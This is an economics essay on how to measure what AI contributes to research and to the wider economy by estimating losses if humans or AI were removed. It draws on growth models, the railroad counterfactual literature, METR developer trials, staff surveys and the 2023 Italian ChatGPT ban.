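The numbers in the three-step project are made up. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) presents a general model of the same kind, with some of its numbers tied to data. In the model, research consists of many tasks. People can do all of them, while machines, which include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI, can do only a share, γ. A laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines to make the fastest progress.

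Progress depends on a kind of average of the output on all the tasks. A parameter called θ determines how much the worst tasks lower that average. The elasticity between tasks is σ = 1/(1 − θ). Jones assumes that θ is negative, so if the output of any substantial share of tasks is zero, progress is zero. An earlier study by Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated θ in hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a median of about −1, or a σ of 0.5. That study varied the people on a team, not the machines, so its estimate may not apply to AI. The three-step project is the extreme case, in which θ is minus infinity and no amount of extra coding can make up for a missing experiment.

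Jones doesn't calculate removal losses, but they can be calculated from his equations. If machines can't do some of the tasks, the loss from removing the humans is 100%. His examples use θ = −1, with machines doing half of the tasks and receiving a third of the budget. With these values, removing the machines would reduce progress by 44% if the laboratory spent the money it saved on hiring more people, and by about 63% if it didn't.

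His own question is how much faster research would become if AI improved. With the same values, he proves that infinitely productive machines would make progress only 2.25 times as fast if they did no more of the tasks than they do now. If AI could do only half of the machine tasks, leaving the rest to equipment such as telescopes and centrifuges, progress would be 1.44 times as fast. But if infinitely productive machines also took over 90% of what human researchers do, progress could be up to 225 times as fast.

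Even at 225 times the speed, the human-removal loss would still be 100%. It would drop to zero when machines took over the last task, with no gradual decline from adequacy to supremacy. This is because Jones treats each task as one that machines either can or can't do, and assumes that laboratories adopt a machine only when it costs no more than a person.

He mentions another way to read the model, in which machines exist for every task but are so bad at some that nobody uses them for those tasks. The human-removal loss would then fall gradually as those unused machines improved, just as it falls with v in the three-step project. This reading seems closer to today's AI, which will attempt almost any research task but does some badly. The loss is also harder to measure under this reading, since laboratories produce little data on machines they don't use.

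Tadepalli applies a similar model to AI research, where faster research leads to better AI and better AI speeds up research. AI takes over a growing share of the tasks but never all of them, so the human-removal loss stays at 100% and AI never reaches adequacy. Tadepalli proves that progress could still accelerate with a fixed number of people and chips. This requires AI to take over tasks fast enough and to increase the work done by each chip fast enough.

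At a σ of 0.61, if AI did 90% of the tasks and had unlimited chips to run on, the company could do about 370 times as much research as its people could alone. Tadepalli also ran simulations with a range of values from the published evidence, and both conditions for acceleration held in 49% of them. Tadepalli cautions that 49% isn't the probability of acceleration, and the model leaves out the need for computing power to run experiments, which could slow progress. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat adequacy as the first sign of runaway progress, because acceleration could begin while the human-removal loss was still 100%.

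### Restrepo's model of an economy that no longer needs people

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) starts from the opposite assumption. In Restrepo's model, AI can eventually do every kind of work that people do, although some kinds may take an enormous amount of computing power, and the world's computing power grows without limit. He divides work into bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which doesn't have to. He suggests that bottleneck work might include energy production, logistics and science, and that supplementary work might include crafts, hospitality and academic economics.

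Restrepo proves that AI ends up doing at least part of all the bottleneck work. If all work is of this kind, output then follows a very simple formula:

Output = c × (Q + E)

Q is the total computing power, E is the computing power it would take to do everyone's work, and c is a constant. People's work counts as extra computing power because, once computers do some of every kind of work, each hour a person works frees up the computing power that would otherwise have done that work. People still earn wages equal to the value of the computing power they save, but their share of total income shrinks towards zero as Q grows.

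If everyone stopped working, output would fall from c(Q + E) to cQ, so the human-removal loss is E/(Q + E). This equals people's share of income, as in the CES formula with σ infinite. If some supplementary work is left to people, the loss is smaller than this, because AI could do that work using a known amount of computing power. The loss never becomes negative, because a person always saves at least a little computing power, so Restrepo's economy approaches supremacy but never reaches it.

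His model also gives a lower bound on the AI-removal loss. He proves that total wages would be at least as high after the transition as before it. People would therefore produce at most cE without any AI, so the AI-removal loss is at least Q/(Q + E). The economy must have reached parity by the time Q exceeds E.

Restrepo puts the world's computing power at about 10^21 operations per second and uses a range of 10^15 to 10^18 for each person. For eight billion people, E would be between 8 × 10^24 and 8 × 10^27. The human-removal loss is certain to be under 25% once Q is three times E, which would take between 24,000 and 24 million times today's computing power. These figures are a poor guide to dates, because an AI may need far more or far less computing power than a brain to do the same job. But they suggest there could be a long delay between AI learning to do all work and the economy no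 longer needing people.

Restrepo ends his paper with a removal test. He writes that today, "if half of us stopped working, the economy would collapse", whereas in the world he describes we would not be missed. The claim about that world follows from his proofs. He doesn't derive his observation about today's economy, but it is hard to doubt if those who stopped included half of all power-station and hospital staff.

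In *Discussion*, a published comment on the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question whether output would grow in proportion to computing power and labour, since scarce materials such as rare earth minerals could limit it. Such a limit would also change the removal losses, for the same reason that the field did in the farm example. Suppose people and AI contribute equally, so that Q = E, but doubling their combined work raises output by only about 41% because the supply of minerals is fixed. Removing either group would then reduce output by 29% instead of 50%.

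They also point out that AI may remain too expensive to use long after it becomes capable. They cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already do, which found that employing people would still be cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

They also object that some work is valuable because a human does it. Spectators watch athletes to see human struggle and achievement, so it is hard to see how any amount of computing power could replace them. Thompson and colleagues don't think this would stop the economy from growing. They describe a production function in which no task is essential, so output can grow without limit if just one task does. Removing the people from such an economy would end professional sport, but the human-removal loss for the whole economy could still be small.

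This is the reverse of Jones's model, in which leaving a single group of tasks undone stops everything. For AI research, the disagreement is about whether a step such as choosing research directions is essential, or whether an AI that chose badly could compensate by running far more experiments.

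## What is removed, for how long, and what may replace it

In a formula, removing the humans means setting one number to zero. For a real company or industry, "remove the humans" is too vague to give a definite loss, and so is "remove the AI". A forecaster first has to decide:

- who or what goes
- how long everyone else has to adapt
- whether the money and computing power this frees can pay for replacements
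- what counts as output
- whether people count as needed if they are there only because the law requires them.

Any of these decisions can change which side of a threshold a sector falls on. Economic historians faced most of them in the 1960s, when Robert Fogel estimated what the US economy of 1890 would have lost without railroads.

### The US economy without railroads

Historians had assumed that railroads were indispensable to American growth, partly because they were so widely used. Fogel replied that wide use was weak evidence for this. Leunig (2010) explains in *Social savings* that if railroads had been very slightly cheaper than canals and otherwise just as good, they would have taken all the traffic but made the country hardly any richer.

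Fogel therefore measured the social saving, which is the extra cost of moving the same goods between the same places without railroads:

Social saving = (unit cost without railroads − unit cost with railroads) × quantity shipped with railroads

Fogel worked this out in most detail for farm goods, using a method that the economic historian Lance Davis describes in a review of Fogel's 1964 book. For trade between the Midwest and the rest of the country, Fogel compared the cheapest routes with and without railroads, then added the costs of slower boats, lost cargo and canals that froze in winter. For local trade, he allowed for farms so far from water that they would have closed, because a railroad can't be worth more to a farm than the farm's crops are worth. He also drew up 37 extra canals, 5,000 miles in all, that he thought would have been worth building.

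Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, instead calculated the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties. They used these routes to measure each county's market access, meaning how cheaply it could trade with all the others. They then estimated how much farmland values had risen where market access improved between 1870 and 1890, and used that estimate to calculate how far land values would fall if the railroads disappeared. Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, extended the approach to manufacturing.

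| Estimate | What happens without railroads | Loss in 1890 |
|---|---|---|
| Fogel | Only wagons take over | Over a third of national income |
| Fogel | Waterways and wagons carry all the same freight | At most 4.7% of national product |
| Fogel, farm goods only | Waterways and wagons take over, and remote farms close | 2.7% of national product |
| Fogel, farm goods only | People also build more canals and better roads | 1.6% of national product |
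| Donaldson and Hornbeck | Counties lose market access | 60% of the value of farmland |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg | Factories also shrink, but the population stays the same | 5.5% of national productivity, plus Fogel's 2.7% |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg | Factories shrink and the population falls | 27% of national productivity |

The 60% is far larger than Fogel's figures largely because it covers only farmland, which was one part of the economy. Hornbeck and Rotemberg report that the same fall in land values amounts to a national loss of 3.2%, close to Fogel's 2.7%. Some of the remaining gap arises because Fogel had to assume which farms would close, whereas Donaldson and Hornbeck inferred losses from actual land prices, so their estimate includes the value a county would lose because of missing track hundreds of miles away.

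The two studies disagree more about adaptation. In Fogel's estimates, new canals and better roads cut the loss in local farm trade from 2.1% of national product to 1.0%. Donaldson and Hornbeck find that these changes could have offset little of the fall in land values.

The losses in manufacturing are larger because Hornbeck and Rotemberg dropped the earlier studies' assumption that businesses expand until the last dollar they spend brings in only a dollar. In the census data, manufacturers spent about 80 cents on inputs for each dollar of revenue, which suggests that they could have profitably produced more, and railroads encouraged them to do so. For the 27% figure, Hornbeck and Rotemberg also kept workers as well off as they really were and let the population shrink, since fewer immigrants might have come without railroads. Similarly, an AI company that lost its AI might also lose its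 best researchers.

### Who or what goes

Cotra's 25% definition removes only the technical staff of the leading company. Managers could still choose research directions, outside contractors could write and grade training data, and suppliers would deliver chips. Her description of adequacy in Planned Obsolescence bars all humans from AI research and engineering. The test that Cotra and Lee debate removes everyone. An AI that depended on human contractors for good training data might do well under the 25% definition but stop if the contractors left.

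Job titles don't settle who is removed either. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses "researcher" for any member of the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Dismissing every researcher would therefore remove more people at OpenAI than at a company that uses the word only for scientists.

It also matters whether one company loses its researchers or every company does. A single company could still copy its rivals' published methods, but if every company dismissed its researchers at once, any new methods would have to come from AI systems.

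"The AI" could mean every model or just the latest one. Suppose a company's staff produce four times as much with the latest model as with no AI, and three times as much with last year's model. Removing all AI would then cut output by 75%, while removing only the latest model would cut it by 25%. If removing the humans would cut output by 60%, the company is at parity under the first definition but well short of it under the second.

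Economists have a standard way of removing an entire industry from a country's accounts, called hypothetical extraction. Dietzenbacher and Lahr, in *Expanding Extractions*, explain how it works. Input-output accounts record how much each industry buys from every other industry per dollar of its own output. If A is the table of these purchases, x is the list of industry outputs and f is what final buyers want, then:

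x = Ax + f

To remove an industry, the analyst sets its row and column in A to zero, along with the final demand for its product. Solving the equation again gives the output of the remaining industries.

For example, suppose factories buy 20 cents of electricity per dollar of output, and power stations buy 10 cents of factory goods per dollar of output. Final buyers want $90 of factory goods and $10 of electricity. Solving the equation gives about $92.90 of factory output and $28.60 of electricity. Removing the power stations from the equation lowers factory output only to $90, although no real factory could run without electricity.

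The result makes sense only if the factories can import their electricity. Dietzenbacher, van Burken and Kondo (2019) point out in *Hypothetical extractions from a global perspective* that analysts often make this assumption without stating it, and that it causes problems in accounts covering the whole world, because the world has nowhere to import from. Similarly, an AI company that lost its own models could rent a rival's, but if the whole field lost its models, there would be none to rent.

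The traditional method also removes only whole industries, so Dietzenbacher and Lahr tried partial removals with US accounts for 2006. Cutting the government sector's sales to other industries by 10% lowered total value added (gross domestic product) by 0.1%. Also cutting what the sector supplied to final users by 10% raised the loss to 1.9%. Both calculations remove a tenth of government in some sense, but the second loss is nearly twenty times the first.

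### How long everyone else has to adapt

In the first week after a company's researchers left, training runs already under way would continue, and the resulting models might set new records. The AI could therefore pass a one-week test without having done anything.

Lengthening the test can change the result more than once. Cotra guesses that progress would halt within weeks, but that agents might still achieve something over years. Both guesses could be right, in which case the AI would fail a three-month test and pass a ten-year one.

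People also need time to adjust to losing AI. On the first day, programmers would have half-finished code they had never read. After a year, they might have rewritten it, hired colleagues and gone back to older tools. The same applies to Fogel's canals, since nobody could have dug 5,000 miles of them in a season. A claim about parity should give both sides the same amount of time to adjust. Otherwise, a forecaster can arrive at parity by giving the people a week and the AI a year.

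### Replacements

A company that dismissed its researchers could spend their salaries on computing. Suppose salaries had made up a third of its research spending and computing the rest, and its AI could maintain 60% of the previous pace on the existing computing budget. Redirecting the salaries would increase that budget by half. If the pace rose in proportion, it would reach 90%, and the human-removal loss would fall from 40% to 10%. The company would then satisfy Cotra's 25% definition, which it would otherwise miss. Proportional gains are optimistic, and extra chips may not be available, but even much smaller gains could determine whether a company near the threshold meets the definition.

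The harm a customer suffers when a supplier cuts production depends on whether the customer can find a replacement. *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* (2021) gives an example in which a supplier with 10% of its market provides half of one input that a customer needs. If the supplier's production falls by a fifth and nobody else can fill the gap, the customer's output falls by 10%. If the customer can turn to the rest of the market, its output falls by only 1%.

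OpenAI's own computing shifted in a similar way in the summer of 2026, when the company, for security reasons, restricted reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Reinforcement learning declined sharply after the first restrictions in July. From 7 August, OpenAI allowed its Astra-class models to run only in research environments with higher security.

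OpenAI reports that the number of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% the following week. The number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of that decline. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of all allocated GPUs before this drop, and that the total fell by about 2%.

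Research output may have fallen by more than that. If the transferred GPUs achieved nothing in their new use, and an hour of computing had previously been equally valuable on every model, the loss would have been about 15%. It would have been larger if the Astra work was more valuable than the rest. OpenAI measured only computing use, and most of the Astra-class experiments in the weeks before 7 August tested safety and security improvements, so they were a poor sample of normal research.

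The restriction applied to training models, not to using them as research assistants, so the figures don't measure an AI-removal loss. But they show that a company can find other uses for most of its freed computing power within a week. An estimate of the removal loss that assumes this computing power sits idle will probably be too high.

### What counts as output

Cotra's 25% definition measures progress on "relevant benchmarks". AI working alone might keep raising those scores while neglecting research that no benchmark covers. A broader measure would then show a larger loss of progress.

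It is also easy to mistake an input for output. OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every human workday. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described this as more than three days of research output for every day that the human researchers worked. If that were right, and human and agent output simply added up, people would produce 1 part in 4.1 of the total. Removing them would reduce output by 24%, and OpenAI would barely meet Cotra's definition of full automation.

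An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, regardless of how much the agent achieves. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. More than half of the tasks of four to eight hours that agents completed successfully involved human intervention.

Costs can also change the result. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, published with a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, uses METR's time horizon but also requires the AI to work at least as quickly and cheaply as humans. Suppose an AI could continue research at full speed without people, but at ten times the total cost. The loss from removing humans would be zero if output means research per year, and 90% if it means research per dollar.

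A loss can also sound smaller when expressed as a delay. In Davis's summary of Fogel's main conclusion, Americans without railroads would not have reached the income per person of 1 January 1890 until 31 March. Income per person was growing by perhaps 2% a year, so three months of growth was about 0.5%. That is close to Fogel's figure of 0.6% for long-distance farm trade, but far below his upper limit of 4.7% for all freight.

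### People the law requires

Suppose an office uses an AI to write safety reports, and the law requires an engineer to sign each one. If the law stays in force after the engineers are removed, the office can't produce valid reports, and the human-removal loss is 100% however good the AI is. If the forecaster assumes the law is suspended too, and the engineers did nothing but sign, the loss is zero, or negative if waiting for signatures had slowed the work. The same office can therefore fall short of adequacy or be past supremacy, depending on what the forecaster assumes about the law.

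It makes more sense to suspend the law when a milestone is about what AI can do, because otherwise a legislature could undo the milestone by passing a new rule. A forecast of how many people will still have jobs should leave the law in place. Whoever defines the milestone also has to decide whether to suspend company policies. OpenAI's policy is that people decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system, but the company could change it much faster than a country could change its laws.

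Some output also exists only because the law requires it. Leunig observes that few Californians have their cars' emissions tested more often than the state demands, and few British companies check their fire extinguishers more often than regulations require. If such inspections count as output, removing the inspectors reduces output, even though hardly anyone would order the inspections if the requirement were removed too.

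### Dependence and lost skills

Critics can object that a large loss from removing AI shows dependence rather than capability. An AI company would produce nothing without electricity and very little without compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions for a processor, yet neither can do research. The loss may be large only because people have organised their work around AI, as they once did around electric power.

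The objection is right that the AI-removal loss measures how bad the alternative is as much as how good the AI is. For example, Leunig reports that American trunk railroads carried much of the traffic but, in estimates by the economic historian Albert Fishlow, accounted for only 8% of the social saving, because they mostly ran where canals were already good. The most valuable lines were the ones that replaced wagons.

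The alternative can also get worse through neglect. Programmers who stop writing code by hand may become slower at it, which would raise the AI-removal loss even if the AI never improved. OpenAI describes a related change. Several of its teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had run into trouble. Attendance declined in 2026 as agents got good at this kind of troubleshooting, and one team stopped its sessions to work on other improvements. If the agents were removed, researchers who had relied on that team's sessions would have no sessions to return to, though this doesn't show that anyone has lost a skill.

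A forecaster can leave out this deterioration by asking how much people would produce if they had never had AI, rather than if it disappeared tomorrow. Davis describes Fogel's question the same way, as one about a country where nobody had invented railroads. Such a country would have kept improving its canals, though Fogel cautiously assumed that shipping by water would have become no cheaper.

The main reply to the objection is that no threshold depends on the AI-removal loss alone. Adequacy and supremacy don't use it at all, and parity compares it with the human-removal loss. Electricity and compilers produce no research without people, so they never reach adequacy, however much removing them would hurt research.

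The reply only partly works for parity. Suppose people and AI together produce 100 units of research, people alone would produce 40, and AI alone would produce 20. Removing the AI would cut output by 60% and removing the people would cut it by 80%, so the sector is short of parity. If the staff then get out of practice and could produce only 15 units alone, removing the AI would cut output by 85%, and the sector reaches parity with the same AI. A year of retraining might bring the staff back to 40 units and reverse the result. A claim of parity is therefore much more informative if it comes with an estimate of what the AI could produce alone, which stays at 20 units throughout this example.

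## Measuring output without AI: trials, surveys and outages

Removing AI from people's work is much easier than removing the people from an AI company. Researchers have removed AI in trials for a few hours at a time, and Italy banned ChatGPT nationwide in 2023. In surveys, workers only imagine losing AI. Trials and surveys of software work have put the output lost by removing AI anywhere from below zero to 75%. AI improved a great deal in the time between the lowest estimate and the highest, but the two also measured different things.

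### Trials that assign AI by coin flip

METR's trials compare how long developers take over similar tasks with and without AI:

1. Developers list real tasks from software projects they already work on, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature.
2. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip assigns each task to "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed". When AI is allowed, developers can choose any tool, or none.
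4. They do the task, usually have another developer review it, and report how long it took.
5. METR compares the average times, using the forecasts to adjust for tasks that were harder to begin with.

Because of the coin flip, the two groups of tasks should differ only by chance, apart from the AI. Having developers list the tasks in advance also matters. Many other studies count lines of code or pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code), and AI can raise both counts without more work getting done, for example by writing longer code that does the same thing.

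The change in time per task converts directly into an AI-removal loss. If AI cuts the time per task by 18%, developers without AI would finish 18% fewer tasks in the same hours. If tasks take 19% longer with AI, the loss is −19%, so developers would finish 19% more tasks without it.

In its first trial, reported by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to do 246 tasks. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and a typical project had more than a million lines of code. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025. Surprisingly, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The confidence interval, which is the range of effects that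 fit the data reasonably well, ran from 2% to 39% longer.

The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts were even further off. Economists predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning researchers predicted 38%.

Having access to AI slowed these developers down, even though they were free to ignore it, because on average they didn't notice when it was wasting their time. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and one spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the result and doing the work by hand. They also knew their code extremely well, which left less for AI to add. The slowdown seemed to be larger on the kinds of task they had most experience with.

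The 19% figure applies to models that are now far out of date. But the developers' mistake about their own speed is still relevant, because surveys depend on the same kind of judgement.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 and published the results the following February (METR, 2026). It covered 57 developers, 143 code repositories and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The others came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones.

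| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval | AI-removal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% | −19% |
| Second trial, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% | 18% |
| Second trial, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% | 4% |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so the data alone don't rule out that AI had no effect. But METR called the data unreliable and said the true time saving was probably larger. By then, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which affected who took part and what they submitted.

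| What happened | Likely error in the measured time saving |
|---|---|
| More developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI | Too small, because the people who expected most from AI were missing |
| 30% to 50% of developers held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI | Too small, because tasks with large savings were missing |
| METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour | Too small, because fewer developers would put up with working without AI |
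| Developers left some "AI disallowed" tasks unfinished, and one developer finished none of them | Too small, if they gave up on the slowest tasks |
| Developers ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent was running | Too small if they counted the waiting time, too large if they forgot time spent supervising |
| The quality of the finished work differed with and without AI | Could be either |

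METR considers the refusals and the withheld tasks the most serious of these problems. One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Withholding even a few such tasks can change the result. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 2 hours each by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. Across all ten, AI cuts the total time by 52%. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the measured cut is only 10%.

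METR argues that the bias is limited because only a minority of developers and tasks are missing. This is somewhat reassuring, but in this example only one task in ten is missing. The missing developers are also the heaviest AI users, who are probably the most similar to an AI company's staff.

METR has suggested several other designs. It could run shorter, more intensive trials and perhaps pay more, so that fewer developers refuse. It could give developers fixed tasks, which they couldn't withhold, but these would no longer be tasks they had chosen. It could also assign each developer to work always with AI or never with it. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but more of them would refuse to take part, and METR would need more participants to detect the same effect.

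METR also plans to make more use of questionnaires, records of how people use AI, and tests of agents working alone. These methods don't require people willing to give up AI, but none directly measures what people would produce without it.

*We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes having engineers do the same set of tasks with each new coding agent. With 50 tasks averaging an hour each, this would cost roughly $10,000 per model. Different engineers would have to do the tasks each time, since anyone who had seen a task before would be faster. Because the tasks would stay the same, researchers could measure once how long they take without AI and reuse those times, even after nobody was willing to work without AI. However, the tasks would gradually become less representative of what people do with AI.

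### How AI changes which tasks people do

The developer with the 20-hour task might never have done it without AI. If so, losing AI would mean losing the value of that task, which might be much less than the value of 18 hours of the developer's time.

In a note on this problem, METR (2026) distinguishes between the tasks people would do without AI (old tasks) and the ones they choose when they have it (new tasks). In its example, an engineer works eight hours a day and, without AI, writes four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. AI doubles the engineer's speed on pull requests but doesn't help with documents. The engineer still spends half the day on each, and now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

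The old tasks took 8 hours without AI and would take 6 with it, so the uplift on old tasks is 1.33×. The new tasks take 8 hours with AI and would take 12 without it, so the uplift on new tasks is 1.5×. The uplift in value depends on how much the extra pull requests are worth. METR assumes for illustration that value is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests, so the engineer needs some of both to produce any value. Value then rises from 4 to about 5.7, an uplift of 1.41×.

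METR also gives a more extreme version, in which a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The table shows the results for both versions.

| What is compared | Pull requests 2× as fast | Pull requests 5× as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Time for old tasks | 1.33× (25% loss) | 1.67× (40% loss) |
| Value produced | 1.41× (29% loss) | 2.24× (55% loss) |
| Time for new tasks | 1.5× (33% loss) | 3× (67% loss) |

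The order is the same in both versions. The uplift on old tasks is too low because it leaves out the benefit of shifting time to work that AI has made faster. The uplift on new tasks is too high because it assumes that a person without AI would keep doing tasks that are only worth doing with it. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, derive the order from a model in which people have a fixed amount of time and choose the most valuable mix of tasks. The order may not hold if people misjudge how much AI helps with each task, as the developers in METR's first trial did.

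A removal-based milestone should use the uplift in value, because people who lost AI would go back to choosing tasks that were worth doing without it. Uplift in time and uplift in value differ most for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. In one METR example, an academic spends four hours of a working week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. That implies a time uplift of 3.9× for the whole week and an AI-removal loss of 74%. But if the website is worth no more than four hours of ordinary research, the academic could give up AI, spend those four hours on research and lose nothing.

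Some work that people do only because of AI is valuable, though. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude shipped more than 800 fixes in April 2026, which made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Without AI, Anthropic would probably have left the errors unfixed. The loss from removing AI would therefore include the harm from those errors, but not four years of an engineer's output.

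The same problem affects estimates based on records of AI use. In 2025, Tamkin and McCrory estimated that Claude raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. They found that people regularly use Claude for about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and that it cuts the time for the tasks people give it by about 80%, making them five times as fast. A standard formula then gives 0.11 × ln 5, or about 17%. METR thinks this is probably too high, because people give Claude the tasks where it helps most. For example, Claude might translate a pasted paragraph five times as fast as a translator would, without speeding up the rest of the translator's work as much.

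### How surveys ask about life without AI

METR tested how much the wording of a survey matters by asking the same people about both speed and value. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders. The median answer on speed was 3×. The median answers to three questions about value ranged from 1.4× to 2×.

For the three value questions, respondents estimated how long they would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI, how many copies of themselves, all without AI, the team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. Someone who needs two months without AI to produce a month's worth of value should produce half as much value in one month, but the answers about time and fractions weren't this consistent. This suggests that people can't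 estimate value very precisely, even when they understand that it differs from speed.

METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median respondent estimated 1.3× for March 2025 and 2× for March 2026, and forecast 2.5× for March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to what the developers in METR's first trial expected at the time, when AI was actually slowing them down. The survey respondents were different people, and many of them did different work, so the trial doesn't refute their estimates. But it is a good reason to think the 2× estimate for 2026 might also be too high.

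Other details also suggest that respondents overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group it examined, and METR weakly favours the explanation that they knew about the earlier trial and corrected for overconfidence. Seven people gave answers of 10× or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could look at published work by two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain. The sample may also be unrepresentative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

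Anthropic used different wording when it polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026. It asked how their output with AI compared with what it would be without any AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was around 4× with Mythos Preview, which was then more capable than the models most outsiders had.

Anthropic's wording should exclude Cadillac tasks, so an accurate answer would be similar to the uplift on old tasks. By METR's reasoning, the uplift in value would then be 4× or higher. But METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys think of their current tasks despite the wording. Anthropic also thinks the true figure was "somewhat lower", because respondents may not have thought carefully about the wording or their own biases. It still finds it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster with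 AI.

Ryan Greenblatt has proposed a question that would be harder to misread. It asks people how much faster they would have to work without AI to be just as happy as they are with their AI tools. In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), he explains that working X times as fast could also mean having X times as many hours in the week, without getting less productive from tiredness. Respondents can imagine using the speed-up on whichever tasks are most useful without AI, so Cadillac tasks no longer inflate the answer.

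Greenblatt estimated that the answer for engineering work at OpenAI and Anthropic was about 1.6× at the start of April 2026, up from around 1.4× at the start of the year. He thought that asking the same people how long their current work would take without AI might give answers from 3× to 20×. He also lowered his estimate because code written with AI tends to be sloppier, and often nobody fully understands it. The 1.6× is one informed observer's guess, and he didn't survey the engineers.

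| Question | Whose estimate | Uplift | AI-removal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much faster do you work with AI? | METR's respondents | 3× | 67% |
| How much more value do you produce? | METR's respondents | 1.4× to 2× | 29% to 50% |
| How much more do you produce on projects you would have done anyway? | Anthropic's research staff | About 4× | 75% |
| What speed-up would be as good as having AI? | Greenblatt, for engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic | About 1.6× | 38% |

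These differences can change whether a company has reached parity. To be at parity, AI alone must produce more than 25% of the joint output if the uplift is 4×, but more than 62.5% if it is 1.6×. The comparison should use the company's overall research output, which speeds up much less than any one engineer's work.

### When access to AI disappears

Bans and outages avoid some of the problems with trials and surveys. People can't opt out of an outage, and researchers can measure what they produced without asking them. The usual method is difference-in-differences, which compares how output changed among people who lost access with how it changed among similar people who didn't. If output falls by 8% in one country during a ban and by 3% in its neighbours, the estimated effect of the ban is a drop of 5 percentage points.

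On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, then lifted the ban late that month. Economists compared Italian users of GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, with users in nearby countries, but their estimates differ widely.

The first draft of *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found that Italians' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. It measured output by releases, which are versions of a program ready for others to download. Only about 2.4% of users published a release on a given day, so the fall was roughly 1.2 percentage points. The fall appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation, and broader measures of their activity showed no clear change. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought people had probably lost time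 looking for ways around the ban.

The later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), covered more than 36,000 users instead of about 8,000 and compared the four working days before the ban with the four after it. Kreitmeir and Raschky no longer found a significant overall change in output, although Italians closed fewer issues (reported bugs and requests). Less experienced users produced more without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that the chatbot had been giving beginners code with errors they couldn't recognise, or had been distracting them.

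In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied the eight weeks before the same ban, the four weeks during it and the four weeks after it. Among 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal, they found that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4%, as measured by new projects, code contributions and pull requests. Use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. When access returned, activities such as reviewing other people's code rose by 9.6%. Unlike Kreitmeir and Raschky, they found that beginners had gained the most productivity from ChatGPT.

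The longer study is better evidence about a lasting loss. Software projects go through cycles of design, coding and testing, so four days can easily miss the effects on most of them. In the shorter study, the rise in beginners' output peaked two days after the ban and then shrank, so it may not have lasted. Quispe and Grijalba (2024) compared countries that had banned ChatGPT with countries that had not, and also found that access increased coding activity.

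Even so, 6.4% is probably well below the AI-removal loss for people who relied on ChatGPT. The study covered GitHub users in general, and many of them may not have used it. If a fifth had used it and the others lost nothing, the ChatGPT users' loss would have been 32%. Italians could also reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location, and searches for such networks jumped after the ban. Other AI tools, including the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, were still available. AI was also much less useful for programming at the time of the ban than it is now.

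Investors reacted more strongly than programmers. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that shares in Italian companies with high exposure to the technology did about 9% worse during the ban than those with low exposure. Share prices depend on expected future profits, so this gap partly reflects what investors feared would happen if the ban continued.

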